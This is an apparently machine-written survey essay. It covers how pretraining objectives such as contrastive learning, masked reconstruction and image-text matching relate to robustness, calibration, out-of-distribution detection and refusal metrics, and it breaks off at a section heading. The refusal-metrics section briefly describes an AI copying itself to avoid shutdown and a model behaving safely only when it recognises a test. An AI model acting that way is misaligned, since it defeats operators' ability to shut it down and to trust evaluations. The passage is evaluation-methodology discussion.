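# How Pretraining Objectives Affect Robustness and Safety Metrics

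## Pretraining, its objectives and the representations it produces

Pretraining means training a neural network once, on a broad task and a large body of data, and then reusing it for many narrower tasks. A hospital team that wants software to find tumours in tissue slides usually takes a network that someone else has trained on millions of images and adapts it with the team's few labelled slides, rather than starting from random weights. Labels are the bottleneck because they are expensive, while unlabelled photographs and text are plentiful. *Self-supervised Learning*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), cites a labelling company that charged 6.40 US dollars for each image whose objects its workers outlined.

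Reuse also means that many systems are built on the same few networks. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, combines visual features from two general-purpose networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A flaw that such a network acquires in pretraining can appear in every system built on it.

### Encoder, representation and head

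Write the pretrained network as a function $f$, the encoder. It takes an input $x$, say a photograph, and returns a list of numbers $h = f(x)$ of fixed length, the representation. With ResNet-50, an image network that much of this research uses, the list has 2,048 entries. A small function $g$, the head, turns the list into an answer, so the full prediction is

$$\hat{y} = g(f(x)).$$

The simplest head is the linear map $g(h) = Wh + b$. It gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ plus a constant. Solving a task with this head means finding weights whose scores classify the inputs correctly. For "dog or no dog", such weights exist if a flat boundary in the 2,048-dimensional space separates the dog photographs from all the others. If the information is present but no flat boundary separates the classes, a linear head misses it, though a head with one or two hidden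 layers may still recover it. But if the encoder gives two inputs the same vector, so that $f(x) = f(x')$, then $g(f(x)) = g(f(x'))$ for every head, and distinguishing the inputs requires changing the encoder.

Pretraining needs its own head, which developers usually discard afterwards. In the standard pipeline described in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), developers first pretrain the encoder without labels, then use any available labels either to train a lightweight new head or to train the encoder further.

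### The main objectives

A pretraining objective is a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output on a training example is from the right answer. Training changes the weights of $f$ and $g$ in small steps that lower the average loss over the data. The objectives below differ mostly in what counts as the right answer.

In supervised classification it is a label $y$ that a person has chosen:

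$$L = -\log p(y \mid x), \qquad p(\cdot \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W f(x) + b).$$

The softmax turns the class scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. The loss, called cross-entropy, is zero when the correct label gets probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. Most of the other objectives reuse it. The usual training set is ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The choice of classes matters as much as the formula. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points out that ImageNet has a single label for all traffic and street signs. Telling a stop sign from a speed limit sign therefore does nothing to lower the loss.

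Self-supervised learning replaces the human label with a target that a program can compute from the data itself, typically by hiding or altering part of an input and asking for that part back. Rotation prediction is an early and very plain case. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, turned every photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trained a network to classify which turn it had received:

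$$L = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r=1}^{4} \log p\big(r \mid \mathrm{Rot}(x, 90^\circ (r-1))\big).$$

Researchers train networks to predict image rotation for the features this may produce, since the classifier itself has no practical use. They hope that a network can tell an upside-down dog from an upright one only if it has features for heads, legs and the way dogs usually stand. The task fails for photographs of round objects, and it works only because quarter turns leave no traces in the pixels. Rescaling the images instead would have left artefacts that the network could have used to solve the task. Gidaris and colleagues also suspected that the last layers of their network had become specialised in rotation, so which layer to take $h$ from is a separate choice.

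Contrastive learning works with pairs. SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, makes two altered copies, or views, of each photograph by random cropping, colour distortion and blur. Such random alterations go by the name of augmentations. The network maps each view to a vector $z = g(f(x))$. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and views of all the other photographs in the batch serve as negatives. With $z^+$ for the positive, $z^-_1, \dots, z^-_K$ for the negatives and $\mathrm{sim}$ for the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the loss is

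$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^-_k)/\tau)}.$$

This is cross-entropy again, for the task of picking the true partner out of $K+1$ candidates. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates close wrong candidates from distant ones. The name InfoNCE comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals. They show that the best possible score for a candidate estimates the ratio of its probability given its partner to its probability on its own.

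In SimCLR, a batch of 8,192 photographs gives each view 16,382 negatives. One view might show a dog's face with a blue tint and its partner the dog's back in orange. SimCLR distorts the colours because crops of one photograph tend to share them, and a network could otherwise match crops by colour alone and learn little about dogs. When training maps two such views to the same vector, the representation is invariant to the differences between them. Chen and colleagues discard the projection head $g$ after training and keep $h = f(x)$.

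The negatives prevent a failure called collapse, in which the network sends every image to the same vector and thereby matches every positive pair perfectly. Self-distillation does without negatives and needs some other guard. In DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, proposed, two networks of identical design receive different views $x_1$ and $x_2$ of one image. Each returns a probability distribution over a set of output categories that have no preassigned meaning. Training adjusts the first network, the student, to reproduce the output of the second, the teacher:

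$$L = -\sum_{j} P_{\text{teacher}}^{(j)}(x_1)\, \log P_{\text{student}}^{(j)}(x_2).$$

The teacher is not trained directly. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda \theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1. The teacher receives only large crops of an image, while the student also receives small ones, so the student may have to match the teacher's output for most of a dog when given only a crop of its ear. Two operations on the teacher's output prevent collapse. Centring subtracts a running mean, which stops one category from dominating but, on its own, pushes the output towards uniform. Sharpening uses a low temperature, which has the opposite effect.

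Masked reconstruction hides part of the input and measures the error in filling it in. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut a photograph into a grid of 196 square patches, remove a random 75% of them and pass the remaining 49 to the encoder. A small second network, the decoder, then predicts the missing pixels. With $M$ for the set of hidden patches,

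$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2.$$

The language model BERT applies the same idea to text, but typically hides only 15% of the words. He et al. attribute the difference to images being more redundant than text, since a missing patch of sky is easy to fill in from its neighbours but a missing word usually is not. Their method also needs little data augmentation, because each new random mask turns the same image into a new training example. The decoder is discarded after pretraining.

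Pixels contain much that no amount of understanding could predict, such as the exact lie of a dog's fur. Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, therefore predict the representation of the hidden part and leave its pixels alone. In the image version, I-JEPA, from *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), one encoder processes a large visible block, and a predictor network estimates the vectors $s_j$ that a second encoder computes for the patches of $m$ target blocks, usually four, each covering 15 to 20% of the image:

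$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j \in B_i} \lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j \rVert^2,$$

where $B_i$ is the set of patches in block $i$. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, set this loss beside masked reconstruction in a common notation, and the two are the same squared error, measured in one case between vectors and in the other between pixels. The move has a price. Since the network now computes its own targets, collapse is possible again, and I-JEPA guards against it as DINO does, with a second encoder whose weights are a moving average of the first's.

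Image-text matching takes its targets from captions. CLIP, the model of Radford and colleagues, has one encoder for images and another for text, and its training data are 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image vectors $u_i$ and text vectors $v_i$, all scaled to length 1, the loss is the contrastive one applied in both directions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i \cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,u_i \cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,u_i \cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,u_j \cdot v_i}}\right).$$

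A photograph of a beagle has to find its own caption among 32,768, and the caption has to find its photograph. SigLIP, from Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, drops the competition within the batch and treats each possible pairing as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(y_{ij}\,(t\, u_i \cdot v_j + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

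with $y_{ij} = 1$ for a true pair and $-1$ otherwise. Since nearly all pairings in a batch are false, the learned constant $b$ starts at $-10$, which makes "no" the default answer. Whether any of this is self-supervised is partly a matter of taste. People wrote the captions, though not as labels for a training set, and Radford and colleagues note that earlier papers on the same idea called it unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

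Language models such as the GPT series use next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The loss is small if the model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". In a language model, the encoder is the stack of layers that turns the text so far into a vector, and the head turns that vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Unlike SimCLR or the masked autoencoder, a language model keeps its head after pretraining, because it uses the head to predict each token it writes.

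### An objective is only part of a method

The formulas above do not fully determine what a network learns. A pretraining method combines an objective with data, augmentations and a training schedule, and a published model also has a particular architecture and size. These factors tend to change together.

The DINO family shows how much can move under one name. Caron and colleagues trained networks of up to 85 million parameters on ImageNet. Siméoni (2025), in *DINOv3*, presents a successor with a larger dataset, a larger model and a new loss term. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, the largest DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.689 billion images that its makers collected from public Instagram posts. The smaller versions, including the four that the benchmark covers, are products of distillation: their training consisted of imitating the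 large one. The loss is no longer a single objective either. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for tissue slides that follows the DINOv3 recipe, minimises in its final stage a sum of the form

$$L = L_{\text{DINO}} + L_{\text{iBOT}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{Gram}}.$$

The iBOT term trains the model to predict the teacher's vectors at hidden patches, much as a JEPA does. The Gram term keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier checkpoint, because long training tends to degrade local detail. If DINOv3 does better or worse than DINO on a safety measure, the names alone don't show which of these changes caused the difference.

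Radford and colleagues warn that their comparison of CLIP with an earlier system, Visual N-Grams, does not isolate the method, because CLIP had ten times the data, nearly a hundred times the computation per prediction and probably over a thousand times the training computation. A cleaner comparison changes only the loss. Zhai and colleagues did this for SigLIP by training a second model on the same images and captions with CLIP's softmax loss. Even then, the loss affects how large a batch fits in memory, since four of their chips could hold 4,096 pairs with the sigmoid loss but only 2,048 with the softmax loss.

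Augmentations are hard to classify as part of either the objective or the method. In contrastive learning they determine which pairs of inputs count as the same, so two SimCLR runs with the same loss formula, one with colour distortion and one without, train on different tasks. It is probably best to treat augmentations as a separate factor and to check whether both sides of any comparison used the same ones.

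### Ways of reusing a pretrained model

The lightest way to adapt a model is a linear probe. The developer freezes $f$, computes $h$ for each labelled example and trains only $W$ and $b$. For ResNet-50 and 1,000 classes, the probe has about two million weights, compared with 23 million in the encoder. Caron and colleagues also use a nearest-neighbour vote, which needs no further training. It gives a new image the most common label among the 20 stored images with the closest vectors.

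Fine-tuning continues training on the new task and changes some or all of the encoder's own weights. He et al. treat linear probing and full fine-tuning as two ends of a continuum. In their larger network, which has 24 blocks of layers, linear probing tunes none of the blocks, full fine-tuning tunes all 24, and any number in between can be tuned.

Researchers disagree about whether linear probing or fine-tuning gives a fairer picture of pretraining. Radford et al. prefer linear probing because fine-tuning can repair a poor representation and so hide its flaws. He et al. argue that linear probes miss strong but nonlinear features, which account for much of the strength of deep networks. Both points are correct, and they matter for safety comparisons because probing measures the representation that pretraining produced, while fine-tuning measures one that a deployed system would be more likely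 to contain.

Zero-shot use needs no labelled examples. With CLIP, the developer writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a beagle.", and the text encoder turns it into a vector $w_c$. The prediction is the class with the largest $u \cdot w_c$, where $u$ is the image vector, so the vectors $w_c$ act as the weights of a linear head. The words around the class name help to show which meaning is intended, since ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine. SigLIP models work the same way, and *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that users typically apply a softmax over the classes at prediction time, although the models were trained without one.

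Language models can also be applied to a task through in-context learning, in which the task description is part of the input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction ("Translate English to French"), from one-shot and few-shot prompts, which add one or several worked examples. GPT-3, the model in that paper, could typically fit 10 to 100 examples in its input. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the examples as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs, which the model continues. The model's weights do not change, and Brown and colleagues leave open whether it learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its pretraining. In work on images, "few-shot" usually refers instead to training a probe on a handful of examples per class, which does change the weights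 of the head.

Most people only use language models that have gone through post-training, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The behavior they see therefore depends on both pretraining and post-training.

### Three questions about safety

A deployed model should handle blurred, unfamiliar or deliberately altered inputs, and its stated confidence should match how often it is right. A language model should also refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. A pretraining objective may help with one of these demands while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. Methods do score differently on different metrics, but that alone does not show that the objective is the cause.

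An encoder trained to ignore colour may suit a car detector that has to work under street lamps, but may work very badly for a machine that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones. Where effects are uneven like this, the representation might be adjusted to each task during pretraining, in the head or through fine-tuning, each of which has its own limits.

A developer who ships a single model cannot use a different encoder for each kind of failure, so it matters whether one representation can serve several safety goals at once. Any gain on one goal has to be compatible with what the other goals require of the same vector.

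## What each robustness and safety metric measures

Most of the metrics for image models start from clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that a model classifies correctly. Write $F(x)$ for the class to which the head gives the highest score. With $N$ test images $x_n$ and correct labels $y_n$,

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[F(x_n) = y_n],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Adversarial, corruption and distribution-shift accuracy use the same formula on harder images.

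### Accuracy on harder images

Adversarial accuracy assumes an opponent who knows the model and may change every image slightly:

$$A_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[F(x_n + \delta) = y_n].$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. A common limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An image counts as correct only if no permitted change makes the model get it wrong. The metric measures robustness to deliberate attacks, such as someone editing a banned picture to get it past a filter.

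Nobody can try every $\delta$, so researchers run an attack, a search that uses the gradient of the loss $L$ to find changes that make the model wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, $\hat{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. A better attack may find errors that another misses, so measured adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on the true accuracy.

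Accuracy under attack depends on how much the attack is allowed to change each pixel, as well as on the attack itself. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, allowed changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and a normally trained network's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 0.0%. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PIXMIX*, allowed only 2/255 on the same dataset, and a similar baseline network still classified 8.7% of the images correctly.

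Corruption accuracy involves no opponent. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as an average over a set $C$ of ordinary kinds of damage:

$$A_{\text{cor}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}(F(c(x)) = y)\big].$$

Their benchmark ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, including motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. Papers often report the result as a mean corruption error, or mCE. For each kind of damage $c$, this divides the model's error rates $E_{s,c}$, summed over the severities $s$, by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

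$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the values for the 15 corruption types. Dividing by AlexNet's error puts hard corruptions such as fog on a similar scale to easy ones such as a change in brightness. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, so it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images.

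Distribution-shift accuracy measures how often a model correctly classifies images that show known classes but come from a different source than its training data. ImageNetV2 was built by repeating the process that produced the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. This metric covers the common case in which a system moves to a new hospital or a new camera. It needs its own tests because *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial damage predicted robustness to these natural shifts weakly at best.

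### Separating robustness from clean accuracy

A model that is more accurate on clean images is usually more accurate on shifted ones too. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

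Effective robustness is the accuracy on shifted images above what clean accuracy predicts. The prediction comes from a pool of ordinary models. As *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) lays out the recipe, researchers convert each model's two accuracies with the logit function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, and fit a straight line with slope $m$ and intercept $k$. For a model with clean accuracy $A$ and accuracy $A_{\text{shift}}$ on the shifted set,

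$$\mathrm{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}, \qquad \beta(a) = \sigma\big(m\,\mathrm{logit}(a) + k\big), \qquad \rho = A_{\text{shift}} - \beta(A),$$

where $\sigma$, the function in the SigLIP loss, reverses the logit. Suppose the fit gives $m = 1$ and $k = -0.6$. The line then predicts 68.7% for the model with 80% clean accuracy and 83.2% for the one with 90%. Their effective robustness is $+6.3$ and $-7.2$ points.

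A model with a positive $\rho$ can still be less accurate on shifted data than a model with standard training. Taori and colleagues measured how well networks trained on adversarial images handle small changes between neighbouring video frames. The networks' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than a ResNet-50 without that training. The paper therefore also reports this difference in shifted accuracy, called relative robustness.

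Another problem in comparing pretraining methods is that the models may have been trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) plots the same ImageNetV2 accuracies twice, once against accuracy on ImageNet and once against accuracy on YFCC, a collection of Flickr images used to train some of the models. For the models trained on YFCC, ImageNet is itself a shifted test set. Low ImageNet accuracy lowers the prediction $\beta(A)$, which can raise $\rho$ even if the model handles the shift to ImageNetV2 no better than others do.

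Dividing by clean accuracy is a simpler correction. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) does this for all three kinds of robustness in its comparison of 326 image models. The division can reverse how two models rank. Suppose model P classifies 60% of clean images and 48% of corrupted images correctly, and model Q classifies 90% and 63% correctly. P scores $48/60 = 0.80$ and Q scores $63/90 = 0.70$, so P ranks first although Q classifies 15 more of every 100 corrupted images correctly.

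Thirteen self-supervised encoders with linear probes have an average distribution-shift ratio (accuracy on shifted images divided by clean accuracy) of 0.59, against 0.58 for comparable supervised models. Their average clean accuracy is lower, at 0.75 against 0.81. Multiplying the average ratio by the average clean accuracy gives roughly 0.44 for the self-supervised encoders and 0.47 for the supervised models, so the supervised models were probably more accurate on the shifted images despite their slightly lower ratio.

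Subtracting clean error has a similar effect. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images before dividing by AlexNet's figures. ResNets have a much lower mCE than AlexNet but do no better on relative mCE. The ratio and the relative mCE help estimate how far accuracy will fall after deployment, but someone choosing a camera system for foggy roads needs to know its accuracy in fog.

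### Wrong labels and uneven errors

Resistance to label noise concerns damage to the training data. In their 2019 pre-training study, Hendrycks and colleagues replace labels at random according to a matrix

$$C = (1-s)\,I + \frac{s}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ receives label $j$. $K$ is the number of classes, $I$ the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones and $s$ the strength of the noise. With ten classes and $s = 0.6$, 46% of the labels stay correct, because a random draw sometimes hits the right class. The researchers train a network at each of 11 strengths from 0 to 1, measure its error on correctly labelled test images and report the area under the curve of error against $s$. A network that trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 scored 28.7%, where lower is better. The failure here is memorisation of the wrong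 labels, which gets worse as training goes on. Human annotators more often confuse classes that look alike, so random noise is an imperfect stand-in for their mistakes.

An average can also hide poor performance on one group of people or images. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, $\min_g A_g$, where $A_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$. Suppose a tumour detector is right on 95% of 900 slides from one hospital and 45% of 100 slides from another. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its worst-group accuracy is 45%. Computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

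Class balance uses the class labels instead, which every classification dataset has. Hesse and colleagues subtract the spread of the class accuracies $A_c$ from 1,

$$B = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}(A_c - A)^2},$$

and combine the result with the same quantity for the average confidence in each class. A model that is right half the time in every class gets a perfect $B$ of 1, so the number means little without the accuracy beside it. It also misses the tumour detector's problem if both hospitals send the same mix of slides with and without tumours.

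### Classifying an unfamiliar image or rejecting it

Out-of-distribution detection measures whether a model flags inputs that belong to none of its classes, while distribution-shift accuracy measures whether it still classifies correctly when inputs look different from its training data. The two are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use "out-of-distribution" for both. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a model trained on photographs of dogs. A drawing of a dog is a covariate shift, because the input looks different but the correct answer is still "dog". A coyote is a semantic shift, because none of the model's classes is right, so the model should flag it. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) defines the two tasks on separate data. What Hesse and colleagues call OOD robustness is accuracy on images such as sketches, and it does not measure detection.

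A detector computes an anomaly score $s(x)$ and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. A standard choice is the negative of the highest class probability, so an image on which the model is unsure gets a high score. The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}\big(s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}\big(s(x_{\text{out}}) = s(x_{\text{in}})\big)$$

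for a random outside image $x_{\text{out}}$ and a random image $x_{\text{in}}$ from the known distribution. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The value does not depend on a threshold, though a deployed system still needs one.

The AUROC for out-of-distribution detection depends on the score used. Tran and colleagues adapted a plain pretrained vision model to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested whether it could detect images from CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.929 with the highest class probability and 0.982 with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation lies from the nearest class average relative to the spread of the data. A difference of a few points between two encoders may therefore reflect how well the chosen score suits each of them.

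Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to this whole way of detecting new classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the network gave them similar representations. They argue that having unusual features or an uncertain prediction is different from being outside the training distribution, and that training only on known classes does not require a classifier to learn the difference. The objection is strong for classes that look alike, but existing methods can still work reasonably well on classes that are less similar to the training classes.

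Researchers disagree about which shifted images a model should classify and which it should reject. Some want models to classify every image of a known class, however damaged. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shifts range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that a detector should catch the latter. That seems right for a medical scan on which an artefact hides the lesion, since no diagnosis from it would be safe. Because of this disagreement, classifying the same image may be scored as correct on one benchmark and as an error on another.

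### Whether the stated confidence is right

A doctor who relies on a model's 95% answers has a problem if a third of them are wrong. Calibration error measures this gap. The version in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), expected calibration error or ECE, sorts predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by their confidence. It then averages the gaps between accuracy $A_b$ and mean confidence $\mathrm{conf}_b$, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$ in each bin:

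$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert A_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert.$$

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap instead of the average. Root mean square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root, so large gaps count more.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence doesn't help find mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 images and gives 90% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0 because its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5, where AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half.

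The other model gives 99% confidence when it is right and 98% when it is wrong. With all its predictions in a single bin, the mean confidence is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.98 = 0.989$ and the ECE is $0.989 - 0.90 = 0.089$. Yet every error has lower confidence than every correct answer, so its AUROC is 1. If a clinic sends the ten least confident cases to a specialist, the specialist reviews all ten of this overconfident model's errors. With the constant model, the clinic can only pick ten cases at random, which will contain one error on average.

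Calibration error also depends on how confidences are binned. If 98% and 99% fall into separate bins, the overconfident model's ECE rises to $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.98 = 0.107$ and its RMS calibration error is 0.31, though the model has not changed. Someone who uses a model's confidence needs to know both its ECE and an AUROC for confidence. Tran and colleagues report both and call the second calibration AUROC.

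### Refusals and choices in language models

Language models answer in free text, so a judge has to classify each reply before anyone can count it. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. For a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones,

$$\text{harmful-compliance rate} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{q \in H}\mathbf{1}[\text{no refusal of } q], \qquad \text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B}\mathbf{1}[\text{refusal of } q].$$

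The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It is best read alongside the harmful-compliance rate, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful-compliance rate of 0 but an over-refusal rate of 1.

The judge's errors matter most when the true compliance rate is low. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and the judge recognises all of these replies but mistakes 3% of the refusals for compliance. The reported rate is then $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.03 = 0.049$, more than twice the true rate.

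A model that has only been pretrained may continue a harmful request with more questions of the same kind, as if completing a web page. Such a reply is neither a refusal nor usable help. An evaluator who counts only replies with usable help will report a lower rate of harmful responses than one who counts every reply except refusals, so a comparison of pretraining methods needs one rule for all models.

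Questions about misaligned choices describe a situation and offer fixed options. An AI system might learn that its operators plan to shut it down, and the options might be to accept this or to copy itself to another server. If $p_q^-$ is the probability that the model gives to the misaligned option in question $q$ and $p_q^+$ the probability of the acceptable one, a simple score over a set $Q$ of such questions is

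$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{p_q^-}{p_q^- + p_q^+}.$$

A model with no preference scores 0.5, as does one that always picks the first option if the evaluator has balanced the order. The score is used as a proxy for harmful behaviour by a system that can act, but it only measures which of two sentences the model chooses. A model might choose the safer sentence and still act badly with real tools, especially if it can recognise the question as a test.

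### Every score is a proxy

Hesse and colleagues describe all their evaluation protocols as proxies and warn that different protocols may lead to different conclusions. In their adversarial tests, for example, self-supervised encoders with full fine-tuning scored 0.24 under FGSM and PGD, while comparable supervised models scored 0.16. Under AutoAttack, a battery of four attacks, both groups scored 0.07. They consider AutoAttack too severe for their purpose because nearly every model without adversarial training scores below 0.1 on it, which makes the models hard to tell apart. The AutoAttack result is more relevant for a system with real opponents, who can use the best attack available.

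A weakness of corruption benchmarks is that a model may have seen similar corruptions in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, but SimCLR's augmentations include blur and colour distortion, which resemble ImageNet-C's blur, brightness and contrast corruptions. Part of a SimCLR encoder's accuracy on corrupted images may therefore come from training on similar ones. For this reason, *PIXMIX* puts methods that train on added noise in a separate comparison.

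Out-of-distribution detection scores depend on which unfamiliar images the researchers chose. The *PIXMIX* tests include random noise, blobs and house numbers, which look nothing like most of the training images, so a high AUROC on them is no evidence that a model would detect unfamiliar images that resemble its training data. Similarly, a low harmful-compliance rate on single English requests doesn't show how the model responds in other languages, or to someone who builds up to the same request across twenty messages.

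## The claim that self-supervision improves robustness

By 2018 most image systems started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, on the assumption that this made them more accurate. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, tested this assumption on object detection. They trained the same detector on COCO, a set of about 118,000 photographs with outlined objects, once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights. They measured average precision, which is high if a detector finds the objects and draws tight boxes around them. With a typical fine-tuning schedule, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 and the randomly initialized one scored 36.8. With three times as many training steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. Random initialization could match pretraining even with a tenth of the photographs. Pretraining sped up training but did not make the finished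 detector more accurate.

In their 2019 pre-training study, Hendrycks and colleagues replied that clean accuracy is the wrong place to look for the benefit. They pretrained networks, with labels, on a version of ImageNet with images of only 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For the tests against attacks they used adversarial training, which attacks each training image first and then trains on the result:

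$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the most harmful change within the limit, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images.

| Measure (%) | Dataset | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy | CIFAR-10 | 45.8 | 57.4 |
| Adversarial accuracy | CIFAR-100 | 24.3 | 33.5 |
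| Label noise, area under the error curve (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 | 28.7 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution AUROC | CIFAR-10 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| Out-of-distribution AUROC | CIFAR-100 | 69.4 | 83.1 |
| RMS calibration error (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| RMS calibration error (lower is better) | CIFAR-100 | 13.3 | 3.6 |

The two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had almost the same clean accuracy, 87.3% from scratch and 87.1% with pretraining. The gains also depended little on similar classes appearing in both datasets. Removing the 153 ImageNet classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10 lowered adversarial accuracy by only 1.04 points and slightly improved the label-noise result.

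The gain in adversarial accuracy required attacks during both pretraining and fine-tuning, since pretraining on unaltered images gave no substantial robustness. In the label-noise test, the pretrained network trained on the wrongly labelled data for 10 epochs, while the network from scratch trained for 100. Part of the gain may therefore come from stopping before the network memorises the wrong labels. Pretraining makes it possible to stop early, but this benefit is separate from learning a better representation.

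### Adding rotation prediction to supervised training

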